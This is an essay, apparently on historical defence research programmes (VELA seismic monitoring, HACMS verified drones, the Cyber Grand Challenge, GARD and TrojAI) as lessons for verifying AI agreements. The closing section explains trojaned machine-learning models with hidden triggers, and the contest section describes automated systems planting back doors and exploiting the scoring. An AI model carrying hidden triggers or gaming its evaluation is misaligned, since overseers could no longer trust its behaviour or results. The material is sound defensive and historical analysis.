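| 1958 | Detect and identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, by Western estimates |
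| Early 1960s | Detect magnitude 4 from over 2,000 miles with the first small US array, but identify events reliably only from about 5 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | Identify events of magnitude 4.5 and above worldwide |
| 1971 | Detect magnitude 4.2 in much of Eurasia, but only 5.0 in parts of the southern hemisphere |
| About 2000 | Detect and locate magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America with the main network of the 1996 test ban treaty |

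American negotiators in the early 1960s wanted to monitor tests above magnitude 4.75. Seismologists reached that level by the late 1960s, even though the network recommended by the Geneva conference was never built. The WWSSN would, however, have needed more stations in Eurasia. In a later revision of the paper, Richards acknowledged more than three decades of research support from ARPA, the Air Force and other US agencies, so he was hardly a neutral judge of whether such research had been worthwhile.

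Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales point out that by the early 1970s the number was approximately zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes, too weak a network and too small a signal from each explosion, all of which made a test ban look harder to monitor than it was.

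### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later, but it would not accept a fixed quota of inspections, and it wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American officials thought inspectors had to be able to visit the site of a suspicious event, because seismology left too many events unidentified, while Soviet officials thought the inspectors would be spies.

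VELA narrowed this disagreement over inspections. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, a figure extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936. Better data reduced the estimate to about 40, and VELA results suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year would remain unidentified. The United States lowered the number of inspections it demanded, and after the Cuban missile crisis it said it might accept 8 to 10 a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

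They never closed that gap, and President Kennedy also had to think about the Senate. In March 1963 Romney testified that the proposed system could detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite but only down to 20 kilotons in loose alluvium, and that decoupling could weaken the signal 200-fold. In July Khrushchev agreed to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The resulting treaty still allowed underground tests, and it contained no provisions for verification because each government expected to rely on its own instruments.

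Richards and Zavales think that the perceived weakness of seismology strongly helped to prevent a comprehensive ban. The surface-wave method was only emerging in 1963, too late to affect the talks. A few more years of earlier research might have weakened the technical objection, which is a reason to start such work before negotiations begin. But the extra research probably would not have produced a comprehensive ban. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support the 1963 treaty, one of their conditions was an extensive programme of underground testing. Testing also continued after monitoring reached the level that American negotiators had wanted. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed.

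### The later treaties

The research had a clearer effect once governments had agreed on a limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so verifying compliance meant measuring yield. By the Kazakhstan formula given earlier, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who used the Nevada formula for that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating.

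The Reagan administration said that several Soviet tests had likely violated the treaty's limit. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that extensive statistical studies had found the tests consistent with the limit, according to a paper from the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification arrangements between 1982 and 1990, and the Senate then gave its consent. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, credit these talks with producing new procedures and changing attitudes about Soviet compliance. They also think the talks show how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

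ARPA contributed more directly to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, which send their records to an international data centre. ARPA had paid for that centre's prototype, which grew out of a seismic research centre it already funded. Negotiators in 1958 had only a single test and a method that did not work, but those in 1996 could point to working equipment.

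Better equipment did not settle the argument over whether a complete ban was verifiable. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor such a ban even if a country took extreme measures to avoid detection. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction in terms, because no technology can rule out every very small explosion. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because both leave somebody to decide how small a secret test is tolerable. That decision can't be made from seismology alone, and an AI agreement would require a similar one however good the monitoring instruments were.

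Politics mostly determined when governments signed treaties and how much those treaties banned. Research made some of them much easier to verify and removed one respectable reason for refusing a wider ban, but it could not make governments want one. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and the treaty has still not entered into force. In February 2026, Richards was due to give a seminar that covered what happens when policymakers are hostile to a conclusion the technical community strongly holds, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026).

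### Shared records, a permanent user and unsteady money

VELA's managers could gain more from common instruments and wide access to records than from a contest between rival teams. The case for rival teams depends on a second success adding little to the first. But one seismic station's P-wave record cannot locate an event, and each extra station improves the estimate and covers more of the world. Teams competing on separate private networks would also have had good reason to withhold records that the others needed.

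The WWSSN greatly benefited earth science. Before it, about 20 per cent of the readings that seismologists used to work out how a fault had slipped were inconsistent with one another. With its records, the figure fell below 1 per cent. The new data also confirmed a prediction that the sea floor along ocean fracture zones moves in the opposite direction to the one geologists had assumed, which was important evidence for plate tectonics. VELA had contributed about $9 million to the network by 1967, less than a twentieth of what the programme spent on seismology before 1970. The US Geological Survey published scans of the network's old films in 2025 (Ringler, Holland and colleagues, 2025, *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans*).

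*Seismograph diplomacy* (Lund Jacobsen, 2020) reports that the United States presented the network to host countries as basic seismology and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. The Eastern Bloc, China and France did not join the network.

Unlike most defensive research, VELA also had a user from the start. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which ran the US system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, needed better methods whether or not anybody signed a treaty.

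Funding lasted for decades but varied widely. The National Research Council puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not adjusted for inflation, including the cost of building and running the large arrays. ARPA's budget for seismic research and array development fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and the fall was even larger in real terms because US prices nearly doubled over that period. The budget recovered to $18 million in 1982 and was $16 million in 1987.

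The WWSSN nearly collapsed much earlier. It cost less than $1 million a year to run, but the Defense Department began withdrawing its funding around 1967, and no other agency took over the full cost. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year to keep the network running, while ARPA was spending about ten times as much on other seismic work.

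University research had a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to start a separate university programme under the Air Force, which issued 57 grants or contracts. The programme had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The National Research Council argued that unstable budgets drive the best researchers into other fields, and that expensive, urgent systems development had tended to displace basic research under ARPA. The council's panel was arguing for more research money and gave no count of who had stayed away, but its explanation is plausible because seismologists with other funding had little reason to depend on this programme.

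ARPA's formal role ended with a Defense Department reorganisation in 1996, the year negotiators finished the comprehensive treaty, but AFTAC carried on. It had recently hired several well-trained seismologists despite orders to cut staff, and the council found that these hires had brought new research into routine monitoring more quickly.

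## HACMS: vehicle software proved correct, then attacked

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme set out in 2012 to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. Researchers rewrote much of the software on a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, proved certain properties of the new code, and gave both aircraft to professional hackers, who failed to break in. The last demonstration took place in 2017. Unlike VELA, which had AFTAC, HACMS had no permanent user, and in 2025 DARPA was still trying to get defence contractors to adopt the results.

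### How a proof about a program works

Suppose that a drone must not climb above 120 metres. Its software takes the current altitude *a* and a requested climb *c*, both whole numbers from 0 to 120, and returns a target altitude. The specification is that for every such *a* and *c*, the target must equal the smaller of *a* + *c* and 120. A programmer writes:

t = a + c; if t > 120, return 120; otherwise return t

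This program passes the obvious tests. A climb of 20 from 50 metres gives 70, and a climb of 25 from 100 gives 120. But it can fail if the drone's processor stores each whole number in eight bits, which can hold only −128 to 127. If the drone is at 100 metres and the operator asks for 30 more, the sum of 130 wraps round to −126. Because −126 is not greater than 120, the program returns it as the target.

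Anybody who tried to prove the program correct would run into this problem. When *a* + *c* is more than 120, the proof needs *t* to be more than 120 as well, but that holds only if the sum is at most 127. The programmer can avoid the large sum:

if c > 120 − a, return 120; otherwise return a + c

120 − *a* always lies between 0 and 120, so it fits in eight bits. If *c* is larger than 120 − *a*, the sum would be over 120, and the right answer is 120. Otherwise, the sum is at most 120, so it also fits and is the right answer. These two cases cover all 14,641 pairs of inputs. A tester could try every pair here, but two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, and a proof like this would not need to be any longer to cover them.

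People make mistakes in proofs as well as in programs, so researchers write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be small. They don't have to trust whoever or whatever found the proof, which is why ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) would let AI systems write the proofs.

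### What a proof does not cover

The proof above does not show that 120 metres is the right limit, or whether it should be measured from the ground or from sea level. If the specification had required only that the target not exceed 120, a program that always returned 0 would have met it, and the drone would never have taken off.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine, and it no longer applies if, for example, a memory chip flips a bit. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, some of them in CompCert. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. Regehr's group tested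 CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding the kind of middle-stage errors it had found in every other compiler it tested.

A proof also cannot protect people from being deceived. The HACMS team proved that its quadcopter drops every message without valid credentials and eventually acts on every valid one that reaches it. An attacker who tricked the operator into handing over the credentials could therefore command the drone. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier, so even perfect code would leave most of that cost in place.

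### Five technical areas and no contest

DARPA posted the HACMS solicitation on 23 February 2012, with responses due on 10 July. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), a briefing for possible applicants, outlined three phases of 18 months each, from late 2012 to early 2017. The slides offered contracts, cooperative agreements and other transaction agreements, but no grants, and gave no total budget. They divided the work into five technical areas:

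- Military vehicle experts would choose defence vehicles and apply the other teams' results to them.
- A second group would develop formal methods for parts of operating systems.
- A third would do the same for control systems, the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle.
- Integrators would combine the tools into one workbench and the verified components into working vehicles.
- A red team would attack the vehicles at the start and at the end of each phase.

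DARPA planned to group the builders into design teams, and a researcher could belong to more than one. It would not evaluate the teams against one another and did not expect to drop any, so the pressure on them came from the red team. This differs from the usual picture of an ARPA-style programme, but it suits the problem. A verified operating system is of little use to a helicopter without control software to run on it, so each group's success made the others' more valuable, much as each seismic station in VELA made the other stations more valuable.

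Each vehicle team worked on an open-source vehicle that everyone on the programme could study and a second vehicle that only researchers with ties to its manufacturer could work on. The air team used a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. Boeing's engineers could then adopt tools that worked on the quadcopter without opening the company's designs to every university on the programme.

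### Rebuilding the aircraft around seL4

The quadcopter's original software was a single block, so an attacker who got into any part of it could get into the rest. In the first phase, the air team replaced most of it. Galois, a company on the team, created Ivory, a programming language that prevents memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which attackers commonly exploit. The team ended up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, out of roughly 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

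The second phase added seL4, a microkernel developed by an Australian research group. A microkernel is a very small version of an operating system's core program, which controls every other program's access to memory and devices. A program running on seL4 can use an area of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", a token that names the object and the permitted actions. The main proof shows that seL4's C code behaves as its specification requires. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further proofs that a program can never gain more authority than the system's policy gives it, and can never change or read data without permission. Those further proofs do not cover timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

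Such a kernel lets engineers contain untrusted software without replacing it. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of this work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the software into several virtual machines with only narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the critical parts, such as communications and cryptography, to run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine. Finally, they analysed the security of the whole system. The solicitation had asked for a "clean-slate" approach, but this method of retrofitting an existing aircraft was probably the programme's most useful result, because armed forces can rarely start from scratch.

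### What the red team could and could not do

The red team had the source code and all the design documents. It had to attack remotely, and the rules excluded physical attacks, hardware flaws and radio jamming. The results below come from Fisher and colleagues and from Klein and colleagues.

| When | What the red team attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | The original vehicles, for six weeks | Serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
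| End of phase 1 | The rebuilt quadcopter, for six weeks | No break-in |
| End of phase 2 | Both aircraft, for six weeks, including from inside the Linux partition with administrator's rights | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
| February 2017 | The helicopter in flight, through rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick | Some subsystems compromised, but the flight remained safe |

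In one test, the red team attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight. The team destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

These tests arguably overstate how secure the vehicles were. The proofs covered only chosen components. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that code written in Ivory is free of memory errors but not necessarily functionally correct. They also had no theorem about the security of the whole aircraft, and their proof about the program that sets up seL4 at start-up applied to a precise model of that program, not yet to its code. DARPA briefed the red team to focus on components that HACMS teams had built, where one would expect the fewest flaws.

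The tests were also short, whereas a hostile state can spend years on an attack. If a six-week attack had a 30 per cent chance of finding a remaining flaw, three independent attacks of that length would still all miss it about a third of the time.

The red team had advantages that few real attackers have: complete documentation and, in phase 2, a foothold inside the vehicle. Six weeks had been long enough to break every one of the original vehicles. The case for the kernel's isolation rests on the proof, and the attacks were mainly a way to uncover assumptions the researchers had missed. Later attackers did no better. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reported that the hackers lost comprehensively.

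This reply is persuasive about remote attacks on the isolated parts, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from formal proof. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and besides proving properties of the code, the team added authentication, divided the software and left out some features. (At the end of phase 1, the secured version could do only about 80 per cent of the original's satellite navigation between waypoints.) Ordinary engineering would have stopped some of the same attacks. A fairer test would have compared the verified quadcopter with one that a competent team had hardened by conventional means for the same money.

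### The cost of the proof

ARIA says verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report 22 person-years for about 10,000 lines: two to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to improve the tools. A second team could reuse the tools, so the 11 person-years are a better guide to the effort the next proof would take. Even at that rate, proving all 100,000 lines of a quadcopter's software to the same standard would take 110 person-years. The seL4 proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of code.

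Other projects have been cheaper, though most of them produced research prototypes. Fisher and colleagues collected these figures, which leave out the nine years that the seL4 team spent on tools:

| Verified system | Size | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | About 10 per cent slower at passing messages than an unverified kernel |
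| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | Its output runs 12 per cent slower than that of a standard compiler at a common setting |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Up to twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 0.5 | 24 per cent overhead |

They suggest two reasons why seL4 was so expensive. Even specifying what a correct kernel should do is hard, and a kernel's parts depend heavily on one another, whereas a compiler works in separate stages that researchers can verify one at a time. They advise verifying only the code on which everything else depends, and writing the code and its proof together instead of trying to verify finished software, of which defence contractors have a great deal.

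### Why most contractors did not adopt it

Some of the results reached users. By the time Klein and colleagues wrote, companies were using seL4 in aerospace and autonomous aircraft, and CompCert was a commercial product. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In the third phase, researchers also carried out "transition studies" on how to use the tools in small ground robots, ships' control systems and networked weapons. Every study ended in a report, but only some included a working trial on part of the system, so the studies are weak evidence of regular use.

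In 2017 Kathleen Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, that contractors would acquire the skills to win those contracts, and that they would then use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. Eight years later, Fisher was telling contractors that they had locks for their doors and were choosing not to use them, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025).

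Contractors may have good reason to avoid formal verification. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary programming tools and demand more work at the start. Verification also delays a product. The contractor faces the extra work and delay immediately, while much of the benefit goes to the armed forces, and only if an attack would otherwise have succeeded. Fisher and colleagues add that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their work. If companies in certain industries had to pay for the damage, verification might become a very good investment.

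Less demanding methods have spread more easily. Facebook built INFER, a tool that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes and rules out only two kinds of error. Facebook's programmers do not need to know any logic to use it.

### Paying for adoption

DARPA now pays for some of this adoption directly. Its Capstone projects with the armed services are meant to measure how much security formal methods add to a working system, and how much money, time and expertise they require. The Air Force was the first service to name a system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone, partly because the technical and cultural barriers were lower there. That is sensible for a first trial, but the requirements may look lower than they would for other systems.

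Fisher announced a smaller scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, in June 2025. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator* offers seed money to developers of formal-methods tools who find a defence company as a partner, although Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, reported that the money would go to defence companies. In each project, a red team assesses a military system before and after the partners apply the tools, to measure the effect and the effort involved. Projects last 18 months. The call was open from 17 September to 5 November 2025, so no project chosen from it can run its full course before May 2027.

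The Accelerator should help if contractors are holding back because they don't know what verification would cost or whether it would work on their systems. It will do much less if they are holding back because their customers don't pay extra for secure software. In that case, contractors will probably stop verifying their software when the seed money runs out, and a requirement in military contracts, as Fisher and colleagues envisaged, would achieve more. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told the June meeting that "Today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", but Fisher said there that a well-resourced adversary could probably still break in, though it would be a lot harder.

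### PROVERS and CLARA

Seed money also leaves open who will maintain a proof after the project ends. When programmers change verified code, the old proof may no longer apply, and somebody has to repair it. The tools in DARPA's PROVERS programme (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) are meant to reduce this repair work and to guide ordinary software engineers towards designs that are easy to verify. Collins Aerospace (2024) described tools that fit into standard development work and let engineers update a proof bit by bit as the code changes, with red-team analysis to show whether the software is more secure. DARPA still described the tools as under development in April 2025. Besides the red team's findings, the natural measure of success would be how many hours a non-specialist needs to repair a proof after a typical change.

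CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) addresses a limitation of HACMS, which could isolate an untrusted component but could not prove that the component did its job well. This limitation is serious for machine learning, because nobody writes down the rules a neural network follows, and for many tasks nobody can write a full specification. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), DARPA thinks developers currently add automated reasoning to a language model or similar system as an extra, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA aims to build systems that tightly integrate learned components with logical reasoning, so that a proof can support the system's conclusions and a person can follow that proof. The proofs must also be feasible to compute, which is demanding given the effort needed to verify seL4's 10,000 lines. DARPA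 was still inviting proposals in February 2026.

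## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014–2016: the first contest between automated defenders

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge dealt with software that already has flaws, whereas HACMS paid researchers to write new software without certain kinds of flaw. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA opened the contest in June 2014, and the seven best systems attacked and defended against one another in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to one analysis, a system that took no action during the final could have come third.

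The format came from capture the flag, a game in which security experts defend their own copies of a set of flawed programs and attack everyone else's. Mike Walker, the programme manager, wanted machines to do this in seconds. According to DARPA (2014), experts at the time could take months to analyse an attack and distribute a repair. DARPA's rules disqualified any team that helped its machine during an event.

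### An operating system that ran nothing else

DARPA built an operating system called DECREE for the contest. An ordinary operating system accepts hundreds of different requests from programs, known as system calls. DECREE accepted seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers. It also had its own file format, so its programs would not run on other systems.

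These limits meant teams did not have to handle all the complications of a normal computer. They also made the contest safer, because an attack on a DECREE program was useless against other software, and made measurements easier to repeat. The organisers controlled every source of randomness they could so that running the same round twice would give the same scores.

The organisers hired authors to write programs with planted flaws. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), the programs ranged from text-based video games to web servers and design software. The machines received only the compiled programs, not the source code. For each program, the author gave the organisers a working attack on every planted flaw, a repaired version, and a generator that could produce thousands of tests of normal behaviour.

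A machine showed that it had found a flaw by submitting a "proof of vulnerability", which was a working attack rather than a proof in the HACMS sense. Crashing the program was enough in the qualifying round, but in the final the attack had to take control of the program or read secret data from its memory.

### How the score worked

It is easy to make a program perfectly secure by replacing it with one that does nothing. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they designed the scoring to prevent this. Each program earned

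score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two scores, one for how many of the normal tests the replacement program passed and one for how much extra memory and processor time it used. In the final, the replacement could use 5 per cent more without penalty.

In the qualifying round, security depended on the share *r* of the author's attacks that the replacement withstood. Let *s* be 1 if it also withstood every attack from other teams, and 0 if it did not. Then

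security = 1 + (r + s)/2

as long as *r* was above zero. If the replacement stopped none of the author's attacks, it scored nothing. One that stopped half of them but fell to a rival's attack scored 1.25. The author's attacks had to count because anyone could register. A team could otherwise have entered fake rivals whose attacks it already knew how to stop.

The evaluation score was 2 if the machine produced a working attack on the original program and 1 if it did not, so a machine could score at most 4 on each program.

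The final had 96 rounds, and the organisers changed the formula. Security was now 2 unless a rival's attack succeeded in that round, in which case it was 1. Evaluation was 1 + x/6, where *x* was the number of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked. The author's own attacks no longer counted. Price and colleagues worked out what four simple strategies would earn per program if the machine carried them out perfectly:

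| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final, with a single rival that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, a repair helped a team only if a rival could attack the original program. But installing a replacement took the program out of service for one round, in which it scored zero, and the other teams could download the replacement and study it.

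Suppose a machine earns 2 points a round for an intact program. If it repairs the program in advance, it loses those 2 points once. If it waits, it loses nothing unless an attack succeeds, in which case it loses 1 point in that round and 2 more while it installs a repair, or 3 in all. If the machine detects every attack at once, repairing in advance scores better only when more than two-thirds of the programs will be successfully attacked. In the final, the machines broke into 20 of the 82 sets of programs, or 24 per cent. One team nevertheless replaced almost all its programs, apparently whether or not anybody had attacked them.

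The organisers also wanted repairs that fixed a particular flaw, rather than general defences that make any flaw harder to exploit. They hoped the limits on memory and processor time would discourage general defences. But the programs were so small that even one extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organisers padded them with an unused document and a pointless calculation on it. Teams found the padding, removed it, and used the room for general defences.

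Rival teams also used tactics that had little to do with repair. One put a fake flaw into most of its replacement programs, and other machines wasted attacks on it. Several hid back doors in theirs in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. Another team's attacks ended in an infinite loop that used up the victim's processor time. Price and colleagues advise future organisers to test a scoring formula against such strategies in advance and to tell competitors exactly what will be measured. DARPA had left teams to work out some of the performance measures by experiment, and some teams got them wrong.

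### Paid in advance or self-funded

Teams could enter in two ways. On the funded track, DARPA chose teams from written proposals and planned to pay them $750,000 each per phase for two 12-month phases. It would use fixed-price contracts or other transaction agreements, and only teams that reached the final would get the second payment. On the open track, entry was free and teams covered their own costs until the qualifying round. Those that reached the final won $750,000 each, and DARPA claimed no rights to their software.

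The qualifying round took place in June 2015. Each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas human contests typically set about ten programs over 48 hours. DARPA (2015) reports that the teams together fixed all 590 flaws known to the organisers, although this does not mean that any one machine came close to fixing them all. The entry figures below assume that DARPA's total of 104 registered teams includes the seven funded ones, and that all seven took part in the qualifying round.

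| | Funded track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 7 | 97 |
| Took part in the qualifying round | 7 | 21 |
| Reached the final | 3 | 4 |
| Finished in the top three | 2 | 1 |

Funded teams did better on average. Three of the seven reached the final, compared with about one in five of the open-track teams in the qualifying round, and funded teams finished first and second. But this is weak evidence that the money helped. If the seven finalists had been drawn at random from the 28 teams, there would have been a 22 per cent chance that at least three were funded. DARPA had also picked these teams because their proposals looked strong, so they might have done well without its money.

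The open track was much cheaper for DARPA. At the planned rate, the funded teams cost $5.25 million before the qualifying round and produced three finalists. The open track produced four, and DARPA paid those teams nothing until they had qualified. They included a group of graduate students in Santa Barbara, four people working from a technology incubator in Georgia, and a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho. Teams this small might have struggled to win a contract on the strength of a proposal. (The fourth was from Raytheon, a large defence company.)

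Somebody still had to pay for the open-track work. A team in the qualifying round had about a one-in-five chance of winning the $750,000 prize, so the prize was worth some $143,000 on average, well below what DARPA was paying a funded team for the same year. The final prizes added to this, but many entrants must have had other reasons to take part, such as reputation or research they were already doing. A contest that needed expensive equipment or full-time staff might attract far fewer such teams. The results support both paying a few promising teams in advance and holding an open qualifying round to find the ones that the agency has missed.

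### Mayhem wins, with a machine that had stopped

The final lasted just over nine hours. The scores below come from *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), an analysis of the data that DARPA released. DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning but did not confirm the third until 7 August.

| System | Team | Track | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Funded | 270,042 | $2 million |
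| Xandra | TECHx | Funded | 262,036 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Open | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Open | 251,759 | |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | Funded | 247,534 | |
| Jima | CSDS | Open | 246,437 | |
| Crspy | disekt | Open | 236,248 | |

Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. Its earlier repairs stayed in place, and it still outscored every rival except Xandra over those rounds.

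Fuzyll also calculated that a machine leaving every program alone from the start would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Most teams would have scored more by doing this, mainly because they lost so many points to faulty or slow replacements and to time out of service. The estimate could be slightly wrong in either direction. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already installed a repair, and they would have worked on an idle machine. An idle machine would also have been an easier target, which would have raised its rivals' scores.

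Fuzyll, who had a small part in an employer's early work on the contest, still thought the design was sound and that the result showed how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. That is only partly convincing, since the organisers had dropped, for the final, the qualifying-round rule that gave machines no credit for doing nothing. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the challenge author's attacks in the final might have shown the machines' ability to repair programs more clearly. The qualifying round is therefore better evidence about repair. In the final, machines found flaws, attacked and responded to one another for hours without human control, which nobody had demonstrated in public before.

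Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON. The organisers, LegitBS, had adopted DECREE for that year so a machine could take part. Walker predicted that anything but last place would be shocking, and Mayhem did come last. It scored 72,047, less than 2 per cent behind the team in 14th place but far behind the winners' 113,555. LegitBS (2016) noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. But the human players were working in a format built for machines, so the narrow gap probably overstates Mayhem's ability relative to theirs.

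### Published code and later research

DARPA released all the code that the machines produced in the final, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive still offers the programs, submissions, scores and tools free for research. *A Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) described the collection as useful because it gave researchers a common set of programs for comparing their systems. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2018) credited the contest with drawing wide attention to cyber reasoning systems in industry and universities, and argued that further progress would depend on machine learning.

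Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish, although DARPA had no claim to it. *Rise of the HaCRS* used it as the basis for a system in which people assist the machine, which the contest rules had prohibited. *Pandora* (2020) used DECREE in its design for a closed network for testing automated attack tools, where DECREE's isolation and repeatability were advantages.

### Why the tools did not transfer directly

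The same isolation made the machines hard to use on ordinary software. According to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), leading systems such as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. It works badly when a flaw appears only if, say, four bytes of the input have one exact value, because a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, records the conditions along each path through the program, and solves them to find an input that reaches the flaw.

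To do this, the tool needs a model of what every system call does. Modelling DECREE's seven calls is manageable, but a tool for Linux needs hundreds of models. Real programs also read files, share memory and talk to other programs, all of which DECREE restricted or ruled out. Paths also multiply as programs grow, and most of the contest's programs were much smaller than real network services.

The machines repaired compiled programs, whereas software maintainers work on source code. Unless maintainers make the same change in the source, the flaw will return the next time they compile the program. They would also need to check that the repair had not broken anything. Each contest program came with a generator of thousands of tests, which few real projects have. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used the source code of real software instead.

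ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, spent more than three years adapting and testing Mayhem with military users, including two Air Force cyber units, the Navy's ship and submarine engineers and an Army research centre. In April 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, awarded the company a five-year contract (C4ISRNET, *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity*, 2020). The company announced the value as "up to" $45 million, so the amount spent may have been lower.

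The contract is good evidence of transition, since these users had tried Mayhem for years before the larger award. The evidence is much stronger for finding flaws than for repairing them. The Defense Innovation Unit named the project *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*, but ForAllSecure (2020) described the product it was deploying as a "next-generation fuzzing solution".

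## GARD and TrojAI: testing defences for machine-learning models

The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge repaired flaws in the code of ordinary software. A machine-learning model can go badly wrong even when its code is flawless, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. In February 2019 two US agencies announced programmes to defend models against people who exploit this. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt mainly with inputs that an attacker has altered. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, funded Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), which dealt with models sabotaged during training.

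### Altered inputs and hidden triggers

DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a person could still read easily but the model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Training had left the model with a weakness that an attacker could find later, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

A trojaned model, by contrast, has a weakness that an attacker planted. It works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular patch on an image or a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal this because there are too many potential triggers to try. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 different five-word sequences.

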